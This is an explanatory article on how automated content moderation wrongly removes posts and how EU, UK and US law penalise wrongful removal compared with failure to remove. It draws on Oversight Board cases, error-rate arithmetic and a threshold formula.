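# Legal accountability for wrongful removals by automated content moderation

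## What a wrongful removal is and how automated moderation produces one

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok set rules about what people may post and enforce them by taking posts down, showing posts to fewer people or closing accounts. This is called content moderation, and software now does most of it. A wrongful removal is the removal, demotion or suspension of a post or account that did not break the rule the platform applied to it. Engineers call it a false positive. The opposite mistake, a missed harm or false negative, is leaving up a post that broke the rule. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform acts against them. British and American law give users less recourse.

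In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless, and the caption condemned the attack. Software at Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the video under a rule against showing "visible internal organs" outside a medical setting, and software also rejected the user's appeal. The case then went to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and whose rulings bind the company. After the Board selected the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. Meta added that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board overturned the removal in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, noting that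 no human at Meta had reviewed the post or the appeal before the Board took up the case.

Much of what outsiders know about how automated moderation works internally comes from the Oversight Board's questions to Meta, so it covers only one company. The Board also chooses cases it considers emblematic. Its decisions are therefore good evidence of how errors happen, but not of how often they happen.

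### From upload to removal

The simplest automated check looks for files that reviewers have already found to break the rules. The platform converts an image or video into a short string of data that identifies it, called a hash, and compares the hash with those of the known files. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* dates automated detection of possible copyright infringement to as early as 2007, and large-scale matching of child sexual abuse material to 2009.

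Matching applies human mistakes as quickly and consistently as it applies correct decisions. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest in which three officers beat a figure on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the same image to a bank for criminal organisations, one of the lists that Meta calls Media Matching Service banks. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, but that safeguard evidently failed.

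The software then removed identical copies across the platform. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed and 210 of them won, yet the image stayed in the bank. Meta's engineers received an automatic alert about the successful appeals, but a month later the company had still not reviewed the entry. Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals give only a minimum. Meta later reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to trace false positives to their source.

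Companies share some lists. In its comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, noted that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes (CDT, 2022). The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs the database. The cartoon probably never went into it, but a mistaken entry there could lead several platforms to remove users' posts at once.

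Matching cannot deal with new content, so platforms also use a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort posts into categories. The classifier gives each post a score, roughly its confidence that the post breaks a given rule. Platforms set a threshold above which the software removes a post, and they often send posts with scores in a middle band to a human reviewer. Large language models, which can read the written policy itself, are now taking over part of the classifier's job.

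Setting the threshold means choosing whether to miss more violations or remove more innocent posts, and the law can influence that choice by penalising only one of these mistakes. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, covering graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It then missed fewer violations but removed more innocent posts, and by 11 December it had not restored the old thresholds. The Board thought this may have contributed to the Al-Shifa removal. The lower thresholds may not fully explain it, because Meta said its software rejected the appeal after the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" of a violation. A post with a high score might well have been removed under the old threshold too, since raising a threshold does little to prevent mistakes a classifier makes with high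 confidence.

An earlier case shows that better detection can reduce automatic removals. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which included uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules expressly allowed this for breast cancer awareness. A nudity classifier removed the post anyway, having failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. The company restored the post in December. By then, the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision observed, the October awareness campaign was over. Meta then improved its detection of text in images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed. Reviewers may still have taken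 some of them down.

Removal is only one of the things that can happen to a post. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video it also barred it from recommendations, which is a demotion: the post exists, but fewer people come across it. A removal may add a "strike" to the user's record, and strikes lead to posting restrictions and eventually to the loss of the account. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that automated systems work so fast that violations can pile up and disable an account. A single wrong classification can therefore cost a user far more than one post. (Meta did withhold strikes for automatic matches during the Gaza war, for this reason.)

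Suspensions can do the most damage. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers and lost it to a wrongful ban for fraud and deception. An automated system rejected her appeal. A suspension can also start from something other than the content of a post. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta gave two explanations, neither of which mentioned anything the coalition wrote. It first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the next day Meta said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts and had wrongly acted against the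 account.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can see the relevant context. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a protest poem as a series of eight text images. Meta's software flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and sent it to a moderator. The moderator, who saw only that image, removed it and applied a strike. A second reviewer upheld the decision on appeal. In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Oversight Board found it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer in that position to tell that the slurs served to criticise the government. Meta's policy experts reversed the decision after seeing all eight images. By June 2026, Meta had also replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites.

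### Measuring the two kinds of error

Suppose users upload 10 million posts, of which 100,000 break a rule. An automated system catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Every post falls into one of four cells.

| | Post breaks the rule | Post does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **System removes it** | 90,000 correct removals | 99,000 wrongful removals |
| **System leaves it up** | 10,000 missed harms | 9,801,000 posts rightly left up |

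Four common measures come out of this table, and they give very different impressions of the same system.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all decisions | 9,891,000 / 10,000,000 = 98.9% |
| Precision | Correct removals as a share of all removals | 90,000 / 189,000 = about 48% |
| Recall | Correct removals as a share of all violating posts | 90,000 / 100,000 = 90% |
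| False positive rate | Wrongful removals as a share of all posts that broke no rule | 99,000 / 9,900,000 = 1% |

A moderation system can be 98.9 percent accurate and still be wrong in more than half of its removals, because violations are rare. If 1 percent of posts break the rules, and the system removes 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, then out of a million posts it removes 9,000 correctly and 9,900 wrongly. About 52 percent of its removals are mistakes. Accuracy is close to useless here, since a system that removed nothing would be 99 percent accurate. The false positive rate is a good measure, but it is easy to misread. It is the chance that a post that broke no rule will be removed (1 in 100), not the chance that a particular removal was a mistake.

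Precision also depends on the share of posts that break the rule, as well as the quality of the software. If 10 percent of posts broke the rule and the system performed exactly as before, precision would be about 91 percent. With violations at 1 percent, the system could reach 95 percent precision without catching fewer of them only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent post in 2,000.

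The same arithmetic illustrates how many more wrongful removals a lower threshold can cause. If lowering the threshold raises recall from 90 to 95 percent and the false positive rate from 1 to 2 percent, the system catches 5,000 more violations and wrongly removes 99,000 more posts. Those rates are invented, and nobody outside Meta knows the real ones for Gaza in 2023, but where violations are rare, a lower threshold tends to add far more wrongful removals than correct ones. Whether that is justified depends on the harm the violations cause. A great many mistakes might be justified to take down 5,000 more images of child abuse, but presumably not to take down 5,000 more images of bare nipples.

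The harms that moderation misses are real, even though there are fewer of them in this example. The Board has also overturned a decision to leave up a Polish post that urged transgender people towards suicide. Meta's software had failed to recognise the post's coded language about curtains "that hang themselves".

### Wrong by which standard

Whether a post broke the rule is a matter of judgement, and often contestable, although the table presents it as known. Meta called the Al-Shifa video "borderline", and the Board admitted that the Argentine poem did not fit neatly into any single exception to the slur policy. Calling a removal wrongful also requires first choosing a standard to judge it against.

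One possible standard is the law. A removal can be legally wrong because the platform took down lawful content as illegal, or because it breached a contractual or statutory duty to the user. But platforms may generally ban things that the law permits, such as nudity, so a post's lawfulness alone does not make its removal wrongful.

Most disputes depend on the platform's own rules, but even these can be unclear. In the breast cancer case, the company told the user that the post had violated Instagram's Community Guidelines, which did not mention breast cancer awareness. The company had not told users that Facebook's Community Standards, which did address the topic, also applied to Instagram and took precedence.

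The Oversight Board also applies the human rights test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction on speech must rest on a clear and accessible rule, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The Covenant binds states, but Meta has voluntarily accepted the standard. The test can lead to a different result from Meta's own rules. The restored Al-Shifa video had a warning screen, and Meta excluded it from recommendations, as was its practice for posts with that kind of screen. The Board found the exclusion disproportionate for a post that raised awareness of possible abuses in war.

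Most published error figures measure removals only against the platform's own rules, so a platform can improve its precision by widening those rules. If Facebook had banned all nudity without exception, the breast cancer removal would have counted as correct. In the EU, platforms must give a reason for each restriction, but *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms tend to cite a breach of their terms of service without specifying which term or why.

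### Isolated and systematic errors

Some wrongful removals are isolated errors, caused by a tired reviewer, an odd camera angle or a post's resemblance to something else. Appeals can correct these reasonably well. Other errors are systematic and recur for a particular language, group, subject or type of content, and correcting one instance does not fix the cause.

Reclaimed slurs are the best-documented example. Meta's rules allow people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed and then restored, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. They included a drag performer's interview and a Hindi video about a Dalit revolutionary whose name contains a caste term. Only one of the five was in English. In another case, Meta had removed a nine-image post about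 the hidden relationships of older lesbians because two of the images contained a Brazilian slur that the poster was reclaiming. Five posts are too few to show how often this happens, but the Board has found the same mistake in a series of decisions, including the Argentine one.

An average can easily hide such a pattern. If half of the 20,000 removals in one language are wrong, but precision is 96 percent across the other 980,000 removals, overall precision is still 95 percent. Meta says that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what staff told the *Guardian*, which is that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Both claims could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. In 2024 the Board asked Meta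 to publish its accuracy audits in a form that allows comparison between languages, but as of June 2026 the company had not yet shared the data.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the law that applies most directly to wrongful removals. It covers online services with users in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* lists social networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel platforms among these services. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain why, and the user can appeal to the platform itself or to an independent out-of-court body. Micro and small companies have lighter obligations. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise most services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main supervisor of very large online platforms, which have at least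 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, which include risks to freedom of expression and the spread of illegal content. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

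## Which laws penalise wrongful removal and which penalise failure to remove

Few laws on content moderation state how sure a platform must be before it removes a post. Most influence that decision indirectly, by penalising wrongful removal more or less heavily than failure to remove.

### How penalties move the threshold

Suppose a platform estimates that a post breaks a rule with probability p. If the platform removes the post, there is a chance of 1 − p that the removal is wrongful, which costs the platform an amount c_wrong. If it leaves the post up, there is a chance of p that it has missed a harm, which costs c_miss. Removal is cheaper on average when

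(1 − p) × c_wrong < p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss).

When wrongful removal and failure to remove carry the same penalty, a platform does best to remove posts that are more than 50 percent likely to break the rule. If the penalty for failure to remove is nine times as large, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The platform then removes many posts that it believes probably broke no rule, and nine in ten of the posts that only just reach the threshold broke no rule. If wrongful removal carried no penalty, the platform would do best to remove every post that had any chance of breaking the rule.

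These are costs to the platform, and they can differ a lot from the harm to the public. A fine is weighted by the chance of having to pay it. Platforms can also lose business, since advertisers dislike appearing beside abuse and users may leave a service that keeps deleting their posts. Fear of losing users is presumably why platforms don't delete everything even where the law would let them. Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio of these costs, so the formula can show the direction in which a law shifts platforms' decisions but not by how much. The formula also assumes that the software's score is a sound estimate of probability. The Al-Shifa case, in which the software was confident but wrong, gives some reason to doubt this.

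Human review changes which posts the software should remove on its own. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform 1 unit, a missed harm costs 9, and a check by a reviewer who never errs costs 0.2. The platform then keeps its expected costs lowest by sending the reviewer every post with a probability of harm between about 2 and 80 percent, and letting the software remove only posts above 80 percent. If a check costs 0.9 or more, review never lowers expected costs, and the software goes back to removing everything above 10 percent. A tight legal deadline has a similar effect because it makes careful checking expensive, so the deadline in a statute can matter as much as the fine.

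### Liability and fines under the DSA

National law, not the DSA, makes platforms liable for what users post. The DSA sets out when a host is exempt. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about (Council of the European Union, 2022). Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or it loses the exemption. Article 7 lets a platform search for illegal content voluntarily without losing the exemption for that reason alone, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. The regulation is listed as in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

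A platform often learns of illegal content from a notice, which anyone can submit under Article 16. A notice amounts to knowledge only if a diligent host could see from it that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". If someone complains that a restaurant review is defamatory, and the host would have to investigate the meal to find out whether it is, the host does not lose its exemption because of the notice alone. In principle, c_miss is close to zero for such doubtful cases, and the host has no legal reason to remove the content. In practice, the host has to guess how a court will later view the notice, and deleting the content is the easy way to avoid guessing wrong.

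That argument is reasonable, but it predates the DSA. *Does the EU's Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that similar duties already existed under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, although member states had more discretion in applying them.

The larger change in the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act was to protect users whose content is removed. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. It covers removals under a platform's own terms as well as removals of illegal content. Other articles require platforms to explain removals and let users appeal them. The maximum fine for breaching any of these obligations is 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover, the same as for ignoring notices of illegal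 content. Equal maximum fines for careless removal and careless inaction are unusual among the laws compared here.

Platforms are less exposed to liability for wrongful removal than for failure to remove. Article 14(4) of the DSA governs how a platform enforces its rules, so a platform that removes an innocent post after a careful process may still have complied. Article 54 lets users seek compensation only for loss caused by a breach of the DSA, so a user would have to prove the breach and the loss as well as the mistake. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, points out that case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act in court alongside the regulators. By contrast, a single illegal post that stays up after a clear notice can expose the host to an ordinary claim under national law.

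The most drastic sanction, a temporary block on the service, also targets failure to remove and is very unlikely to apply to a platform that removes too much. A national regulator can ask a court for a block only if the infringement persists, causes serious harm and involves a criminal offence that threatens someone's life or safety. Peers describes this threshold as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content.

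The expected cost also depends on how regulators use their powers. The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, against X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and restricted data access for researchers. None of those charges concerned wrongful removal or failure to remove posts. The Act's reach is still growing, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms.

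### Copyright filters and the Court of Justice

EU copyright law gives platforms a stronger incentive to remove content. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes services such as YouTube directly liable when users upload protected works without permission. A service can escape liability if, among other things, it makes best efforts to block works that rightholders identified to it in advance. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul this part of the directive, arguing that it would force platforms to filter uploads and so infringe freedom of expression.

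The Court agreed that the rule restricts expression. It accepted that platforms would have to check uploads before publication and, depending on the volume, use automatic tools to do so. *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, notes the Court's view that no valid alternative to such tools currently appears to exist. But the Court dismissed Poland's case because it found the directive's safeguards sufficient.

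One of those safeguards comes close to a legal limit on false positives. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful posts, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court added that states cannot require a platform to block content if the platform would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful. Parody, for example, would need such an assessment because a matching tool can find the borrowed clip but cannot reliably recognise the joke. Users can complain when a platform blocks lawful material.

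It is unclear what counts as adequate. The Court set no maximum error rate, and the law firm Wiggin criticised the lack of detailed guidance on which technologies are allowed. The Court's Advocate General had been more specific and would have allowed blocking only of manifestly illegal content that was identical or equivalent to the protected work. In the formula, that would put the threshold for automatic blocking near 100 percent, and everything else would stay up until someone had reviewed it.

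Germany's 2021 statute requires platforms to presume that certain uses are lawful, such as a clip of up to 15 seconds that a user combines with other material and that makes up less than half of the original work. The platform must generally leave such a clip up while any complaint is pending. This rule protects a class of posts in which mistakes are especially likely, and it works without anyone measuring the filter's accuracy. It also lets some infringing clips stay up for a while.

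The ruling interprets the Copyright Directive, so it does not automatically apply to a hate-speech classifier that a platform runs under its own terms. But its reasoning rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Article 14(4) of the DSA also refers to. A user could plausibly argue that a filter that regularly fails to distinguish permitted posts from forbidden ones is a disproportionate way to enforce those terms.

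### Deadlines for terrorist content and hate speech

The strictest deadline in EU law applies to terrorist content. Since June 2022, hosts have had to remove material within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Those that systematically or persistently fail to do so can be fined up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover. The threshold formula hardly applies to these orders, because the authority has already decided that the content is illegal and the host has no choice. If that decision was wrong, the mistake is the authority's, and both the host and the user can challenge it in court. The host must keep the removed material for six months so that it can be restored.

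When an authority finds that a host is particularly exposed to terrorist content, it requires the host to take preventive measures. If the host uses technical tools for this, the regulation requires safeguards against removing other material, in particular human oversight and verification. Material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes doesn't count as terrorist content under the regulation. A video like the one from Al-Shifa might qualify for this exclusion, but only if a person or software recognises its purpose.

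People cite Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) more often than any other law as a cause of over-removal. Leuzinger recounts that it required large social networks to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros. It set no fine for deleting lawful posts. Lewis (2023) reports that companies, politicians and watchdog groups all warned that the Act could severely hamper free speech. On the formula alone, their concern was reasonable, because the Act raised c_miss, left c_wrong unchanged, and allowed little time for review.

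Some features of NetzDG weakened that pressure. The fines were for systemic failures, so one wrong decision to leave a post up was unlikely to lead to a fine. The German authorities' first fine against Facebook, in 2019, was 2 million euros for allegedly under-reporting the complaints it received. Parliament also added an appeal procedure for users in 2021. Germany replaced almost all of NetzDG in May 2024, when it adapted its national law to the DSA.

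France tried to copy the German model with the Avia law, which would have required platforms to remove several kinds of manifestly illegal content within 24 hours. The Constitutional Council struck down the law's central provisions in June 2020. It reasoned that they could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, illegal or not, because platforms would have had to judge difficult legal questions quickly, without a court, and would have faced a penalty for even a first failure to comply.

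### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run proportionate systems that reduce users' exposure to illegal content, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. These duties have applied since March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act also addresses how certain a platform must be that a post is illegal. Under section 192, a provider must treat a post as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that someone has committed an offence, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is far below the standard of proof in a criminal court. The Act gives no number, and it is debatable whether the threshold is also below 50 percent. Under the DSA, by contrast, a notice has no effect on liability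 unless the illegality is fairly plain, so a doubtful post is safer to leave up under the DSA than under the Act.

The duties towards speakers are weaker. Section 22 requires platforms to "have particular regard" to freedom of expression when they design and apply their safety measures. Ofcom can enforce this duty too, so over-removal carries some risk. But the duty concerns process, and a platform that adopts the relevant safeguards in Ofcom's codes of practice is treated as complying.

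Section 21 requires platforms to have a complaints procedure, and its main right of appeal covers content taken down as illegal. Users can also complain that automated detection was at fault, but only if the platform used it in a way its terms did not describe or permit. A platform that removes a post for breaking its own rules may therefore owe the user less than one that removes the same post as illegal. This gap is serious because most removals fall under the platforms' own rules. The Act partly fills it with stronger duties for the largest services. Once Ofcom has registered such a service in the top category, the service must act against users only in accordance with its terms.

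But British regulation is more concrete than most about accuracy. Before recommending "proactive technology" (tools that look for content before anyone reports it), Ofcom must consider its accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias. Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, providers that use matching to detect child abuse images should balance precision and recall appropriately and have people review a suitable proportion of the matches. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending this approach to other kinds of detection tools, with guidance on how to assess them. None of this sets a minimum precision, so each provider decides what balance is appropriate and must be ready to defend its choice.

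Under the code, a provider that reverses a removal on appeal should also take what steps it can to stop its software from removing the same content again. If Meta had followed such a rule in the Colombian cartoon case, the first of the 210 successful appeals should have been enough to prevent further removals of the cartoon.

### The United States

In the US, the First Amendment restrains only the government, so a user whom Facebook silences has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. *Platform Regulation in the US and the EU* (Tourkochoriti, 2026) contrasts this rule, known as the state action doctrine, with the "horizontal effect" of constitutional rights in the EU, which means that rights can also bind private parties in their dealings with each other. Horizontal effect helps explain how the DSA can require a company to respect its users' freedom of expression.

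Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability as the publisher of what their users post. It also protects them when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Courts have often dismissed suits over removals under the publisher immunity too. Because platforms face almost no legal liability for either missed harms or wrongful removals, their threshold for removing content depends almost entirely on business considerations. The main exceptions to Section 230's protection are federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

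Florida and Texas tried to make platforms legally liable for removing content. Their 2021 laws limited large platforms' ability to take down or demote certain speech, and required them to explain each removal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority nevertheless wrote that curating a feed such as Facebook's is expressive activity that the First Amendment protects, and that a state may not interfere with it to achieve the state's own idea of ideological balance. An American version of Article 14(4) would therefore face serious constitutional objections. The Court did not decide whether a state may require explanations and appeals.

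Consumer law may offer a narrower route to accountability. According to an article in the Network Law Review, American regulators, particularly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have increasingly used platforms' terms of service as a starting point, focusing on how companies enforce their own rules. If a platform promises users an appeal but doesn't provide one, that could be a deceptive practice. However, this would penalise the broken promise rather than the wrongful removal itself, and a company can avoid the penalty by promising less.

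Copyright is the one field of American law with a developed remedy for wrongful removal. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a host keeps its immunity from damages if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from a rightholder. The user can answer with a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. Unless the rightholder goes to court, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice or lose its immunity against the user's claims over that removal.

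This procedure is clever because it gives the host a reason to avoid both wrongful removal and failure to remove, without making it decide who is right. But it is slow, and users have to give their name and address to someone who may want to sue them. It also covers only removals that follow a formal notice, so it does not help much when a platform's own filter blocks a video.

In the US, people who send false copyright notices can be liable for the damage, but only if they knowingly misrepresented something material. A federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* that rightholders must consider fair use before they send a notice. It also held that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough to avoid liability, even if the belief is unreasonable, which leaves careless senders fairly safe. The EU instead requires platforms to suspend people who frequently submit manifestly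 unfounded notices.

The newest American law, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), instead penalises failure to remove. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, if someone published them without that person's consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image, contact details and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual.

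The FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act's platform duties on 19 May 2026. Platforms can face civil penalties of 53,088 dollars per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), and the agency has opened a website where people can report platforms that fail to comply. In September, it was still inviting reports of missed deadlines (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

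The Act gives speakers almost no protection against wrongful removal. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it makes platforms liable only for failing to remove. It shields a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Congress took that clause almost word for word from the DMCA, but left out the DMCA's condition that the platform tell the user and honour a counter-notice. The removal provisions also do not penalise false requests, and they lack the exemption in the Act's criminal provisions for images that are a matter of public concern.

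Suppose wrongly deleting a picture costs a platform 100 dollars in lost goodwill, probably an overestimate. If the platform were certain to pay the full penalty for every missed image, it should delete any picture with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being covered. If it expected to pay for only one missed image in a hundred, the threshold would be about 16 percent. The Act's requirement that platforms "reasonably comply" should weaken the incentive to delete a little, since an honest mistake in a hard case isn't necessarily a violation.

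A low threshold may well be right here, because the harm to victims is severe and hard to undo, whereas most lawful pictures can go back up after a few days. That is a reason to accept more wrongful removals, but it does not explain why someone whose lawful picture is removed should have no way to get it back. Allowing a counter-notice would have done victims little harm if the image stayed down while the platform considered it.

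### The laws side by side

| Law | Penalty for missing harm | Duty towards the wrongly removed speaker | Must anyone measure errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Loss of immunity after a clear notice; fines up to 6% of turnover for breach of duties | Explanation, appeal, proportionate enforcement; same maximum fine; compensation for loss from a breach | Yes, platforms must report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated tools |
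| EU: Copyright Directive, Article 17 | Direct liability for infringing uploads | No blocking of lawful uploads; complaint with human review | No |
| EU: terrorist content regulation | Up to 4% of turnover for persistent failure to meet the one-hour deadline | Information, complaint, court challenge, six-month preservation | No error rate, but hosts must report complaints and reinstatements |
| Germany: NetzDG (largely repealed in 2024) | Up to €50 million for systemic failure | Appeal from 2021; no fine for removing lawful posts | No error rate, but networks had to report on complaints |
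| UK: Online Safety Act | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Complaints procedure; "particular regard" to free expression | In part, through Ofcom's codes on detection tools |
| US: Section 230 | None in most civil cases | None; immunity for good-faith removal | No |
| US: Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Loss of immunity from copyright damages | Notice to the user and restoration after an unanswered counter-notice | No |
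| US: Take It Down Act | Up to $53,088 per violation | None; immunity for good-faith removal | No |

The DSA does the most for people whose content is wrongly removed, so it is surprising that it is accused of causing over-removal. The accusation could still be right, because a law can give users formal rights while also pressuring platforms to delete content.

### Whether the DSA causes over-removal

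Republicans in the US Congress make the most forceful version of this argument. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an interim staff report, argues that the Commission has spent a decade pressing platforms to tighten their rules for users worldwide. Much of the report is polemical, but it draws on internal company documents that the committee subpoenaed. According to these documents, TikTok began editing its global Community Guidelines in 2023 to "achieve compliance" with the DSA. A summary from March 2024 described that year's changes as "mainly related to compliance" with the Act. The new rules covered, among other things, "marginalizing speech", including some coded statements, and media that users present out of context.

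This is the critics' best evidence. It shows that the DSA influenced what at least one platform prohibits, but not that the DSA required those particular prohibitions. Article 14 obliges platforms to set out their restrictions in clear language, so compliance would have meant some rewriting anyway. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU’s Digital Services Act* states that nothing in the Act requires platforms to change what American users can see. The committee replies, in effect, that platforms keep one set of rules for the whole world, so a change made for Europe affects Americans too. Both can be true, because a company may choose to apply everywhere a rule that it needs only in Europe, or one that it does not strictly need at all.

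The European Commission has responded that platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content that someone had reported as illegal (*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). The argument is that if the law were driving removals, one would expect platforms to cite it as a ground for them.

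But the ground a platform records for a removal is little evidence of why it has the rule. Platforms ban most illegal content under their own terms anyway, so a moderator who finds that a threat breaks the terms doesn't need to consult the German criminal code. If TikTok added a prohibition because of the DSA, every removal under it would count among the 99 percent. The figure would be much the same whether the DSA had no influence on platforms' rules or a great deal. It does show that few removals follow directly from a finding of illegality, which weakens the simplest form of the critics' claim, that governments use the Act to order lawful posts off the internet.

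PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, and that 35 percent of the challenges succeeded. This is good evidence that the appeals the DSA guarantees have an effect. It also means that the platforms admitted about 5.6 million mistakes in six months, though the figures do not show whether the DSA helped to cause them.

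Critics in Europe often rely on The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a study of deleted comments. Researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels of media outlets and politicians in France, Germany and Sweden. They collected about 1.28 million comments over two weeks in each country, checked every eight to ten minutes for deletions, and found about 43,500. Legal experts assessed random samples of the deleted comments and found that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were lawful, depending on the country and platform. On average, more than half were ordinary expressions of opinion.

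Those numbers don't measure the DSA's effect, because the researchers collected the comments in June and July 2023, before the Act began to apply to the largest platforms at the end of August. The researchers also could not tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, the owner of the page, or the person who wrote it. The lawful comments included spam, and insults that a platform's rules may forbid.

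The report suggests instead that NetzDG may have caused over-removal, because the share of deleted comments that were lawful was highest in Germany, at 99.7 percent on Facebook and 98.9 percent on YouTube. Its own data give only weak support for this. YouTube comments disappeared most often in Germany, at 11.5 percent against 7.2 in France and 4.1 in Sweden. On Facebook, however, the German deletion rate was 0.58 percent, about half the French rate of 1.19, although France had no equivalent law in force. An earlier Danish study with a similar method, which the report cites, found that only 1.1 percent of removed comments were illegal, the same share as on YouTube in Germany, though Denmark had no such law.

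France's lower share of lawful deletions may also have had more to do with events than with law. The French collection period included the police killing of a 17-year-old, Nahel, and the riots that followed, and many of the deleted comments were about these events. A heated fortnight could easily produce more illegal comments, and so raise their share of deletions, without any change in how cautious the platforms were.

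The Future of Free Speech suggests that deleting lawful posts may be a more serious problem than leaving illegal ones up. The study cannot support that comparison because the experts assessed only comments that had disappeared and did not check how many illegal ones were still up.

*Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, by Alkiviadou (2025), who works for the same think tank, argues more specifically that tight deadlines, vague legal definitions and reliance on AI lead platforms to remove too much under both NetzDG and the DSA. Deadlines are a good explanation for NetzDG and would be a better one for the Take It Down Act. They fit the DSA less well, since it requires a "timely" response to ordinary notices but sets no number of hours. Vague definitions are a more plausible problem there, particularly where the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce risks to civic discourse without specifying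 which posts create them.

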